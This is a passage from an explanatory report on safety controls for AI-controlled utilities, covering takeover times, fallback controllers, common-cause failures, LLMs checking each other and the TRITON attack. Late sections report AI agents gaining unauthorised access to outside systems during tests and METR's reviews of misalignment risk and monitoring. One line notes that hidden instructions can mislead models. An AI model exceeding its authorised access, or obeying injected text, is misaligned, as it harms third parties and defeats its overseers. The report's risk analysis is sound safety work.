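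Bainbridge's paper argues from a few earlier studies, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. Later experiments, mostly with drivers, have measured parts of it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, based on an earlier analysis of 520 cases. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

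Some drivers are much slower than average, so a designer who plans for the average driver would endanger them. Drivers can also take longer in heavy traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Earlier warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

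A fast takeover can still leave a driver in danger. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under supervision. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these events, the minimum time to collision, assuming neither car changed speed, was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

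This doesn't prove that taking over made the drivers less safe, because the gap was already shrinking and might have shrunk further under the automatic system. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road the whole time, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began to act before the system disengaged. A control-room operator who has to work out which of 200 alarms matters will probably need far longer to respond.

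### Takeover with AI advice

AI could help by telling the operator what has failed and what to do. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. All 42 people in the main comparison had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Half of them also had an AI assistant that detected faults early and suggested steps.

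In the two simpler faults, operators with the assistant reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms. The third fault brought a flood of alarms, and operators had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. In that fault, the assistant's only statistically clear effect was that operators acknowledged more alarms. The assistant didn't clearly reduce the error rate in any of the three faults, though with 21 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

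Ordinary alarm prioritisation did better in the hard case. Amazu and colleagues found that during the alarm flood, a group that had it made fewer errors than a group with no help. They ran dozens of such comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. Still, a small utility should probably prioritise its alarms before it buys an assistant.

Advice can also make people worse at noticing what the adviser has missed. Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave pilots different kinds of AI support in a realistic task. Pilots who received only recommendations relied on them too heavily and thought less about matters beyond the system's limits. They also tended to be slower than pilots with continuous support, which helped pilots follow the situation as it developed. But continuous support worked less well when an abnormal situation interrupted normal flight, and a takeover usually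 begins with such an interruption.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same tendency in other fields, including medical diagnosis. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and follow its advice even when that advice is wrong. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. None of this work tested experienced operators in a real control room with a current AI model, so the effect at a utility remains uncertain.

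### What a fallback or a partial stop needs

A fallback controller avoids much of this difficulty. It takes over in a fraction of a second, and its performance doesn't decline through lack of use. If it can run the process indefinitely, an AI shutdown becomes a minor event, even on a grid. Runtime assurance provides a way to hand over control early enough for the fallback to recover the plant, but whether the fallback works also depends on conditions outside the plant.

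A fallback has to work when many sites need it at once. Suppose 100 batteries of 50 megawatts each use the same AI service, and each drops to zero output when it loses the connection. If a government orders the model shut down while all of them are at full output, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts within seconds. A grid with 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve would have to cut off customers. If each battery instead reduced its output steadily over half an hour, the grid would lose about 167 megawatts a minute, which other power stations could probably replace. That requires a local controller in every battery, enough stored charge, and a grid operator who knows what all 100 will do.

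A partial stop has to act on the variable that is causing the problem, which the customer disconnections in Spain did not. It also has to leave the rest of the system better off, as parking a robotaxi at the kerb does and stopping it in a junction does not. Meeting both conditions requires power and working controls until the run-down ends, so whoever orders the shutdown must not switch those off.

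After the fallback takes over, people still have to find the fault, decide when the AI may return and restart whatever has stopped. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A fallback that takes over without an alarm could run for weeks before anyone noticed that the main controller had failed. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. This practice would reduce K-water's savings from automation, but its operators would know how to dose water when they had to.

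Whether a person or an automatic system responds should depend on the time available. Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown for a process that can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening. If failure comes within seconds, the response has to be automatic. Where no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

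## Whether the controls fail independently

A limiter, a fallback controller and a trip protect a plant well only if a single event seldom disables several of them. The accident calculation for the dosing plant multiplied the limiter's failure chance of 0.1 by the trip's 0.01, which assumes that the two fail separately. In full, the rule is

P(both fail) = P(limiter fails) × P(trip fails, given that the limiter has failed)

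With one dangerous command a year, the limiter fails about once every ten years. If one in 20 of those failures has a cause that also disables the trip, an accident happens at least once every 200 years, instead of once every 1,000 years if the two failed independently.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several controls fail from one shared cause. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, course material from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause, such as a wrong setting, and a coupling factor, which exposes several devices to that root cause. The table gives examples for the dosing plant.

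| What the controls share | How one event can disable more than one |
|---|---|
| Software | The limiter and the trip run the same program, and one bug freezes both |
| Power | The AI and its fallback controller lose the same supply, so the water gets no chlorine |
| Network | An intruder who reaches the limiter can also reach the trip |
| Data | The AI and the trip use one chlorine sensor, which sticks at a low reading |
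| Staff | A technician calibrates two sensors with the same faulty test solution |
| Supplier | One bad update changes the limiter and the trip on the same night |

The shared sensor is the worst of these. A fault that makes it read low causes the AI to add too much chlorine and also keeps the trip from reacting. A separate sensor for the trip is cheap by comparison.

### The beta-factor sum

The usual measure of shared causes of failure is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the share of one channel's failures that are common to all channels, where a channel is a complete chain from sensor to switch.

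Suppose the plant adds a second trip identical to the first, and either one can stop the pump. For two such channels, Rausand and Lundteigen give

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term is the chance that both channels have failed separately. The second applies the single-channel formula, λT / 2, to the failures they share. The trip has two undetected dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test, so λT is 0.0175 and its PFD alone is about 0.009. If the two trips fail independently, β is zero and

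PFD ≈ 0.0175² / 3 ≈ 0.0001

If β is 10 percent,

PFD ≈ (0.9 × 0.0175)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.0175 / 2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 ≈ 0.001

The second trip therefore makes the protection about nine times as reliable, rather than nearly ninety times. Shared causes account for about nine-tenths of the remaining PFD, so a third identical trip would lower it only from 0.00096 to 0.00088.

| β | PFD of two trips | Improvement over one trip |
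|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 86 times |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.001 | 9 times |
| 15% | 0.0014 | 6 times |
| 20% | 0.0018 | 5 times |

The choice of β matters a great deal, and engineers often have to estimate it. IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and environment. The answers give a β of 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves, and 0.5 to 5 percent for logic solvers. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary.

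Field data suggest that the usual estimates of β are too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed β values of 11 to 20 percent for equipment that a standard data handbook had put at 5 to 7 percent. A designer who assumed 5 percent for the two trips would claim SIL 3, but at 15 percent the trips reach only SIL 2.

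The causes were mostly mundane. In one case, 11 shutdown valves failed because someone had chosen a type that opens on failure where the plant needed one that closes. In another, poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. A second valve of the same type would have had the same fault.

β varied widely around these averages. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5 to 40 percent between installations, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. The estimates also varied with the statistical method, so Hauge and colleagues relied partly on judgement. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the common-cause values using much more operating data.

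### Programs that different people wrote

Having separate teams write the software for each channel can weaken the coupling. The system then votes on the outputs, or moves to a safe state if they disagree. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signal control around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the results differed. This arrangement is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake.

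*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

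Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, while the published statistics imply that this would have happened in about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

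The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers can't calculate the reliability of separate programs by assuming they fail independently, but they did not conclude that separate programs are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal.

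AI coding agents have since made extra programs very cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

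Voting still helped, though it removed only the mistakes that programs did not share. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other programs in its groups easily outvoted it. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, as one would expect if two of the three members shared the same fault.

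Using different AI models makes failures somewhat more independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that fully independent failures would have given, compared with 24 percent when all five came from the same model. The failures overlapped more on extreme inputs. This matters for a utility because storms produce extreme inputs, and a storm is when the plant most needs its backup.

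### One AI model checking another

A utility might also use a second AI model to check the first one's decisions while the plant is running. Research on language models suggests that the second model would miss many of the first one's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

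They probably don't explain all of it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, still found correlated errors on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and split the errors they shared into two parts. If the models wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both accept is

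p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, 0.5 percent of false claims would be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.28, the average in one of the study's main tests, that share rises to about 2.3 percent, nearly five times as high. Across the study, the second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors.

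Choosing a checker from a different model family made little difference. In one test, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the fraction of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another test, that fraction rose slightly. A more accurate checker helped more than one from a different family. However, Gorbett and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them small, without letting them reason first, so a strong current model might be a better checker.

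Adding more models has limits too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With an average error correlation of 0.39, they were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes, and by this formula no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Human annotators were more independent, at 5.8 votes on the same measure. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that are sometimes ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

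Ambiguity is less likely to explain shared failures in mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. That is more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so testing models two at a time can underestimate how often all of them fail. Current models would probably solve some of those 17 problems, but better models can still share the errors that remain.

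If a checker at the dosing plant also caught only two-fifths of dangerous commands, 0.6 a year would still get through. An engineer who treated the checker as an independent layer with a PFD of 0.01 would expect 0.01 a year. None of these studies tested dosing models, so the real figure could be much better or worse. Until a utility has measured this figure at its own plant, it should use a second model as an extra alarm and give it no credit in the accident calculation.

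The checker will be more useful if it works from different information than the model it checks. A second model that reads the same stuck chlorine sensor will probably approve the same wrong dose. The limiter could catch the error because it relies on the flow meter instead. Shared information also exposes both models to the same attack, since hidden instructions in a maintenance note can mislead every language model that reads it.

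### The TRITON attack

In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That system was supposed to work even if everything else failed. According to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*, the intruders put malicious software called TRITON on a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. When the software tried to change a controller's program, the controller detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely.

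Several parts of the design had failed by then. Network segmentation should have kept the intruders from reaching the safety workstation. Someone had also left the system in "program" mode, which allows changes and should have been used only during maintenance. The controller was an older model with a software vulnerability, according to Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats* (2018).

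Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* points out that the controller was also triple-redundant. Three channels protect well against a component wearing out, but they offer little protection against someone who can change the program in all three, so β for that kind of attack is close to 100 percent.

The safety system still stopped the plant when it detected a problem in itself. Its maker, Schneider Electric, correctly says the system worked as designed, but the shutdown was also lucky. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that a bug in the malicious software prompted it. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* cites Schneider's spokesman as saying that the attackers probably did not intend the shutdown, and that without it the intrusion would probably have gone unnoticed. The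 plant might then have run for months with safety trips that the attackers could disable. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that the same controller would stop a better-written attack.

After the attack, Schneider advised customers not to leave the switch in the "program" position and began work on a fix for its older controllers, thousands of which were in use. The malicious code would not have worked on newer controllers. In December 2017 the Canadian government issued an alert, although it had no sign of a widespread campaign. In early 2018 Schneider called for a new cybersecurity culture across the industry.

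If an attack like this gave an intruder control of both the AI and the trip at the dosing plant once in 100 years, and the intruder used them to overdose the water, that alone would cause ten times as many accidents as the original calculation predicted. A second identical trip would not reduce this risk. A physical switch that nobody can turn remotely, with an alarm whenever it is in the "program" position, would give much more protection.

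### What a mechanical trip cannot sense

Some engineers would avoid the problem by using a trip with no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or a circuit of relays. An attacker can't reprogram such a device over a network, and a bad update can't change its settings. It would have been a real advantage against TRITON.

But mechanical devices can also fail from a common cause. Hauge and colleagues counted 148 dangerous undetected failures among 2,356 pressure relief valves, and 32 of those failures, or 22 percent, shared a cause with at least one other. Rust disabled two groups of three neighbouring valves, and plugged exhaust lines disabled five valves at once. The researchers proposed a β of 11 percent for relief valves, not much below the 15 percent they proposed for electronic sensors. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three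 parts of a triply redundant system.

The stronger argument for a mechanical trip is that it fails for different reasons than software does, such as rust or a plugged pipe rather than malware. One trip of each kind should therefore share fewer causes of failure than two of the same kind, although a flood or a careless maintenance team could still disable both.

A mechanical trip also senses very little. A relief valve opens only when the pressure reaches a preset value, so it can't detect chlorine, a slow leak, or a dose too low to kill bacteria. A relay circuit can respond to chlorine if it has a chlorine sensor, but the sensor can drift or get dirty, and removing software from the logic doesn't fix that. A fixed mechanical limit also can't adjust to changing conditions. A pump just big enough for the daytime dose can still deliver that dose at night, when there is less water, and mechanical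 relays with the same settings would have disconnected the generators in the Iberian blackout just as early.

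## What each control does to total risk

A utility that can't afford every control needs to know which one would prevent the most harm. Nobody appears to have compared secure design, testing, fallbacks and shutdown on the same AI-controlled plant. The nearest evidence comes from conventional control systems, insurance claims and calculations with assumed inputs.

### The comparisons that exist

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, suggests that field data is scarce partly because some controls seldom reach working plants. Some promising defences need full access to the model, plenty of labelled data or frequent retraining, which a utility that buys its AI from a vendor often can't provide. Research prototypes also tend to lack features operators need, such as a safe fallback or a guaranteed maximum time to detect a fault.

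Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, compared controls for two invented AI agents. One agent drives a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits something, and the other processes loan documents at a bank. The researchers traced how corrupted data could lead to harm in each case. By their calculation, the controls cut the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77 to 51 percent for the robot and from about 30 to 22 percent for the bank agent.

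Karim and colleagues then weakened one control at a time. The robot's risk rose most when its response or its detection of faults was weak. The bank agent's risk rose most when detection was weak, and only modestly when response or recovery was weak. The most important control therefore depended on the system, even though the method was the same. The percentages mean little because they are based on values that experts assigned, not measured rates.

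Better data exist for conventional cyberattacks on OT. In 2025 Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, published an analysis by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan of a decade of security incidents and claims. The analysis estimates how much each of five common controls reduces financial risk. The law firm Reed Smith lists all five figures.

| Control | Average reduction in financial risk |
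|---|---|
| A plan for responding to incidents | 18.46% |
| Defensible architecture, such as a segmented network | 17.09% |
| Network monitoring | 16.47% |
| Fixing the riskiest vulnerabilities first | 13.87% |
| Secure remote access | 12.18% |

This ranks preparing for an attack slightly ahead of preventing one, but the ranking is weak. Only about six percentage points separate the first control from the last. The press release on Business Wire calls the leading controls those "most correlated with risk reduction", which doesn't show that they caused it. A company that rehearses for attacks probably also spends more on security generally, so other measures may account for some of the reduction attributed to its response plan. Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns* adds that incidents are still underreported in some regions.

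The analysis also includes financial losses. Dragos reports that 70 percent of OT breaches cause indirect costs, such as lost production. A response plan can reduce these costs by shortening an interruption, so it rates well on a financial measure, but it would do less for people who have already drunk water containing too much of a treatment chemical.

A company can't add the five percentages together either. They sum to 78 percent, but if each control removes its percentage of the risk the others leave, the five together remove 57 percent. The true figure may be lower, because companies that have one of these controls often have the rest.

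### Where control-system faults begin

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) classifies 34 incidents by the stage of the control system's life at which the fault arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage for each stage, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
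| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification error means the engineers asked for the wrong thing. At the invented dosing plant, a limiter that caps the pump's rate instead of the concentration would belong in this row, even if its builders followed the specification exactly.

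FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control-system failures are already built in when operation begins. That share covers only specification and design, and including installation would raise it to nearly two-thirds. This supports spending more effort early, but HSE's selection of cases makes the numbers less reliable. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases with obvious, preventable defects. Such a collection tends to leave out obscure or unforeseeable failures. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could lie between about 29 and 61 percent.

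The cases are also old. The 2003 edition kept the 1995 incident analysis unchanged, and HSE maintained that its lessons still applied. The lessons about specification probably do, since someone still has to define a good dose for a learned controller. The share of incidents attributed to later changes could well be higher with AI, because a plant that retrains its model every three months makes four major changes a year.

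Faults with the same origin can need different controls. A trip can catch an overdose caused by a bad specification for the AI, but not one caused by a bad specification for the trip itself. Testers who only check each system against its specification will pass both the AI and the trip, so they need to start from the hazard, for example by asking what dose reaches customers at the lowest night flow.

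Few later data sets sort incidents by stage. The insurance engineers' data on 100 refinery and chemical losses cover what each plant was doing when it caught fire or exploded, but not the stage at which the fault began. An article from the Society of Operations Engineers (SOE) describes another HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents and names maintenance and fault-finding as the main dangers, but doesn't give the share of incidents linked to each. In one case, an engineer entered a machine through a gate whose interlock should have kept it stopped, but the interlock had failed and the machine restarted.

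The article also warns that companies don't always check interlocks and emergency stops regularly. If technicians at the dosing plant missed three tests in a row on a trip that should be tested yearly, its PFD would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, and the accident rate would quadruple even if the AI stayed the same.

### AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented AI agent incidents to come to light in 2026 all began during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. One partner company had built all four evaluations, so the incidents are closer to a single failure than to four separate ones.

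By contrast, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its July hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The other six models in the exercise did so in one of their 79 runs. The OpenAI agent that set off the Hugging Face breach was also in a security test.

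In HSE's scheme, the misconfiguration would probably count as an installation fault, and AISI's choice to allow internet access as a specification fault. Waymo's stalled taxis in December 2025 are harder to classify, because the cars were in ordinary service and the company had changed the system by adding more of them.

Developers look hardest at their own tests, so these incidents don't show that testing is the most dangerous stage. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million, largely from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious, but this search wouldn't reveal a wrong dose at a customer's waterworks. None of the incidents involved a physical plant, so they are weak evidence about which control a plant needs most.

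### The dosing plant with an intruder

A utility without field data can calculate how each control would affect total risk under stated assumptions. The hypothetical plant started with one dangerous command a year, a limiter that fails one time in ten and a trip that fails one time in a hundred, which gave 0.001 accidents a year.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the dangerous commands come from an intruder who has also disabled the trip. The limiter still works against the intruder nine times in ten. There are then two ways for an accident to happen:

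ordinary commands: 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00095 a year

intruder's commands: 0.05 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.005 a year

The total is 0.00595 a year, nearly six times the original figure. The intruder sends only one in 20 of the dangerous commands but causes 84 percent of the accidents.

The utility could improve the trip so that it fails one time in a thousand. This changes only the ordinary accidents:

0.95 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.0051 a year

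which removes about 14 percent of the total. Or it could halve the intruder's share, perhaps with tighter remote access and a physical switch that prevents changes to the trip's program. If the other half of those commands then face a working trip, the total is

0.975 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.025 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0035 a year

which removes about 42 percent. Halving one factor therefore prevents nearly three times as many accidents as a tenfold improvement in another.

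The 5 percent is an assumption, though, and nobody has published a figure for it at a real utility. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Accidents a year | Removed by a tenfold better trip | Removed by halving the intruder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.006 | 14% | 42% |
| The intruder sends 1% of dangerous commands | 0.002 | 45% | 25% |
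| The original trip fails 1 time in 10 | 0.0145 | 59% | 16% |
| The intruder also disables the limiter | 0.051 | 2% | 49% |
| A further harm that no sensor detects occurs once in 200 years | 0.011 | 8% | 23% |

The ranking reverses in the second and third rows. With the original trip, the two measures are equally good when the intruder's share, q, satisfies

0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.001 = ½ × q × (0.1 − 0.001)

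which gives q ≈ 0.018. If the intruder sends fewer than about one dangerous command in 56, the better trip prevents more accidents.

At the original 5 percent, the better trip would also reduce total risk more if security measures cut the intruder's share by less than 17 percent, rather than by half. The insurance analysis put the effect of individual controls at 12 to 18 percent. It measured financial loss, so the comparison is loose, but if one security control cut the intruder's share by a similar amount, the two options would reduce total risk by about the same amount.

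### Why no ranking holds everywhere

When every accident has to get past the same independent layers, the accident rate is the rate of dangerous commands multiplied by the limiter's PFD and the trip's PFD. Halving any of these halves the accident rate, whether it is a rate of once a year or a chance of one in a hundred. A designer should therefore look for the factor the plant can halve at the lowest cost, which isn't necessarily the largest number.

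Once accidents can happen in several ways, a control helps only with those it can affect. Roughly,

share of accidents removed = share the control can affect × proportion of those it prevents

In the first example, the trip can affect 16 percent of the accidents. Making it ten times better prevents 90 percent of those, or 14 percent of all accidents in the example. Karim and colleagues likewise give a control no credit on a failure path that doesn't pass through it, and they multiply the benefits of different controls only where their effects are roughly separate.

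The same rule lets us compare the other controls at the plant. Suppose the AI's own errors come in bursts of five when unusual water arrives. If staff switch off the AI after the first dangerous command, they prevent the other four, or 80 percent of its errors. But switching off the AI doesn't stop an intruder who commands the pump directly, so it prevents only about 13 percent of all accidents. It also depends on someone noticing the first command, which nobody will do if the limiter blocks it without an alarm.

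Resilience mainly changes how much harm each accident does. A fast public warning that halves the number of people who drink overdosed water halves the harm from both kinds of accident, whoever caused them. This reduces total risk more than either measure in the first example, unless the intruder also stops the warning. The attackers in Ukraine tried something similar when they flooded a call centre with calls.

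The cost of each control can change the order again. Say a serious overdose would cost $100 million in compensation and repairs. The better trip then saves about $86,000 a year, and halving the intruder's share saves about $248,000. If the trip costs $20,000 a year and the security work $150,000, both are worth buying. But a utility with only $20,000 to spend should start with the trip, which saves over $4 for each dollar spent, while the security work saves less than $2.

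That assumes the utility can achieve a tenfold improvement. A second trip of the same kind wouldn't quite achieve it if the two share even 10 percent of their failures. HSE's *Control systems* also counts everything a safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety system, so a better sensor alone may not be enough.

The protective layers also cannot respond to harms that no sensor detects. For example, chlorine can react with organic matter in the water to form harmful by-products, which usually have to be measured in a laboratory. The chlorine reading would be normal, so the trip would not activate. Only better design, testing that includes laboratory samples, or using less chlorine would reduce this harm.

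Nobody knows what share of the dangerous commands intruders send, so a utility should look for measures that work well whatever the share is. A physical switch that reliably kept intruders from disabling the trip would remove 83 percent of accidents if intruders sent 5 percent of the dangerous commands, and half if they sent 1 percent. Such a switch is also cheap. Few real measures work perfectly, but even a switch that stopped half of these intruders would match the security work in the first example.

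### METR's judgement on limited capability

AI developers face a similar question about what keeps their models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) answers it with a chain of claims about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also says Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. If such a model did exist, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

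This is a qualitative version of the dosing calculation. The model's abilities and goals determine how often it attempts dangerous actions, and monitoring is a protective layer. The two may not be independent, because a model with strong covert capabilities would also be better at evading monitoring.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that it was low as of July 2026, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the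 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is a fairly light expert judgement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Limited capability also offers less protection as models improve. It was already part of the reasoning in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had far more access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

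The finding transfers only partly to infrastructure. A model needs considerable skill to work against its developer for months unnoticed, but even a regression model with six inputs could overdose a town's water by mistake. A utility also has to worry about attackers, who can use more capable models than the utility's own. And a plant can have protections that don't depend on understanding the AI. The chlorine trip measures the water, whereas a developer's monitors often have to judge from a model's text and actions whether it is working against the developer.

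The finding is more relevant to a utility's AI agents. If an alarm assistant is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to get into the control network, an automatic upgrade to a newer model could remove that protection. The utility would have to reassess the assistant at every upgrade or, better, give it no connection to that network. For the dosing itself, the utility can permanently limit capability by using a small model that outputs one number and can't plan, write code or use tools.

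### How strong the evidence is for each control

The evidence for these controls ranges from measurements at working plants to informed opinion. Much of the best evidence comes from systems without AI.

| Control | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws, and insurance claims | Field data, from ordinary software and conventional attacks | A similar result for learned models |
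| Testing before use | The limits on what failure-free trials can prove, and the CrowdStrike outage | Calculation and a single case | How many accidents testing prevents |
| Response plans and manual operation | Insurance claims, and the recovery in Ukraine | Field data, as a correlation and a single case | Recovery from a failure of AI |
| Conventional trip | About 12,000 maintenance notifications from oil and gas installations | Field data and calculation | How often AI would call on it, and how it fares against intruders |
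| Fallback controller | Simulated reactors and microgrids, and mathematical proofs | Experiment and calculation | Failure rates at working plants |
| Second AI model as a checker | Language models that share errors | Experiment | Tests on models that control equipment |
| Takeover by a person | Studies of drivers and of students at a simulated plant | Field data and experiment | Experienced operators with current AI |
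| AI shutdown | AISI's halt to its own agents, and legal analysis | A single case and expert judgement | A forced shutdown of a model that essential services use |

The control with the strongest evidence may not prevent the most accidents. Engineers understand trips better than anything else in the table, but a better trip was the weaker choice in the first example. The data on trips cover sensors and valves that fail on their own, whereas the result in that example depended on an intruder.

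The most useful experimental results are for fallback controllers, because researchers ran the same AI with and without the safety check. But the main results from the simulated reactor cover only runs in which the fallback could succeed, so the benefit in a working plant is likely to be smaller.

AI shutdown has the weakest evidence, partly because emergencies that would justify it are rare. Its value also depends on resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that society should become more resilient to the harm an emergency shutdown would itself cause. It offers no measurements, but a simple calculation supports the idea. Suppose a rogue model could do $20 million of damage at a utility, and switching it off would cost $1 million in lost service. Switching it off is worthwhile only if the chance of a real emergency is above 5 percent. If a good fallback cuts the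 cost to $50,000, the threshold drops to 0.25 percent, so staff can act on a much weaker warning.

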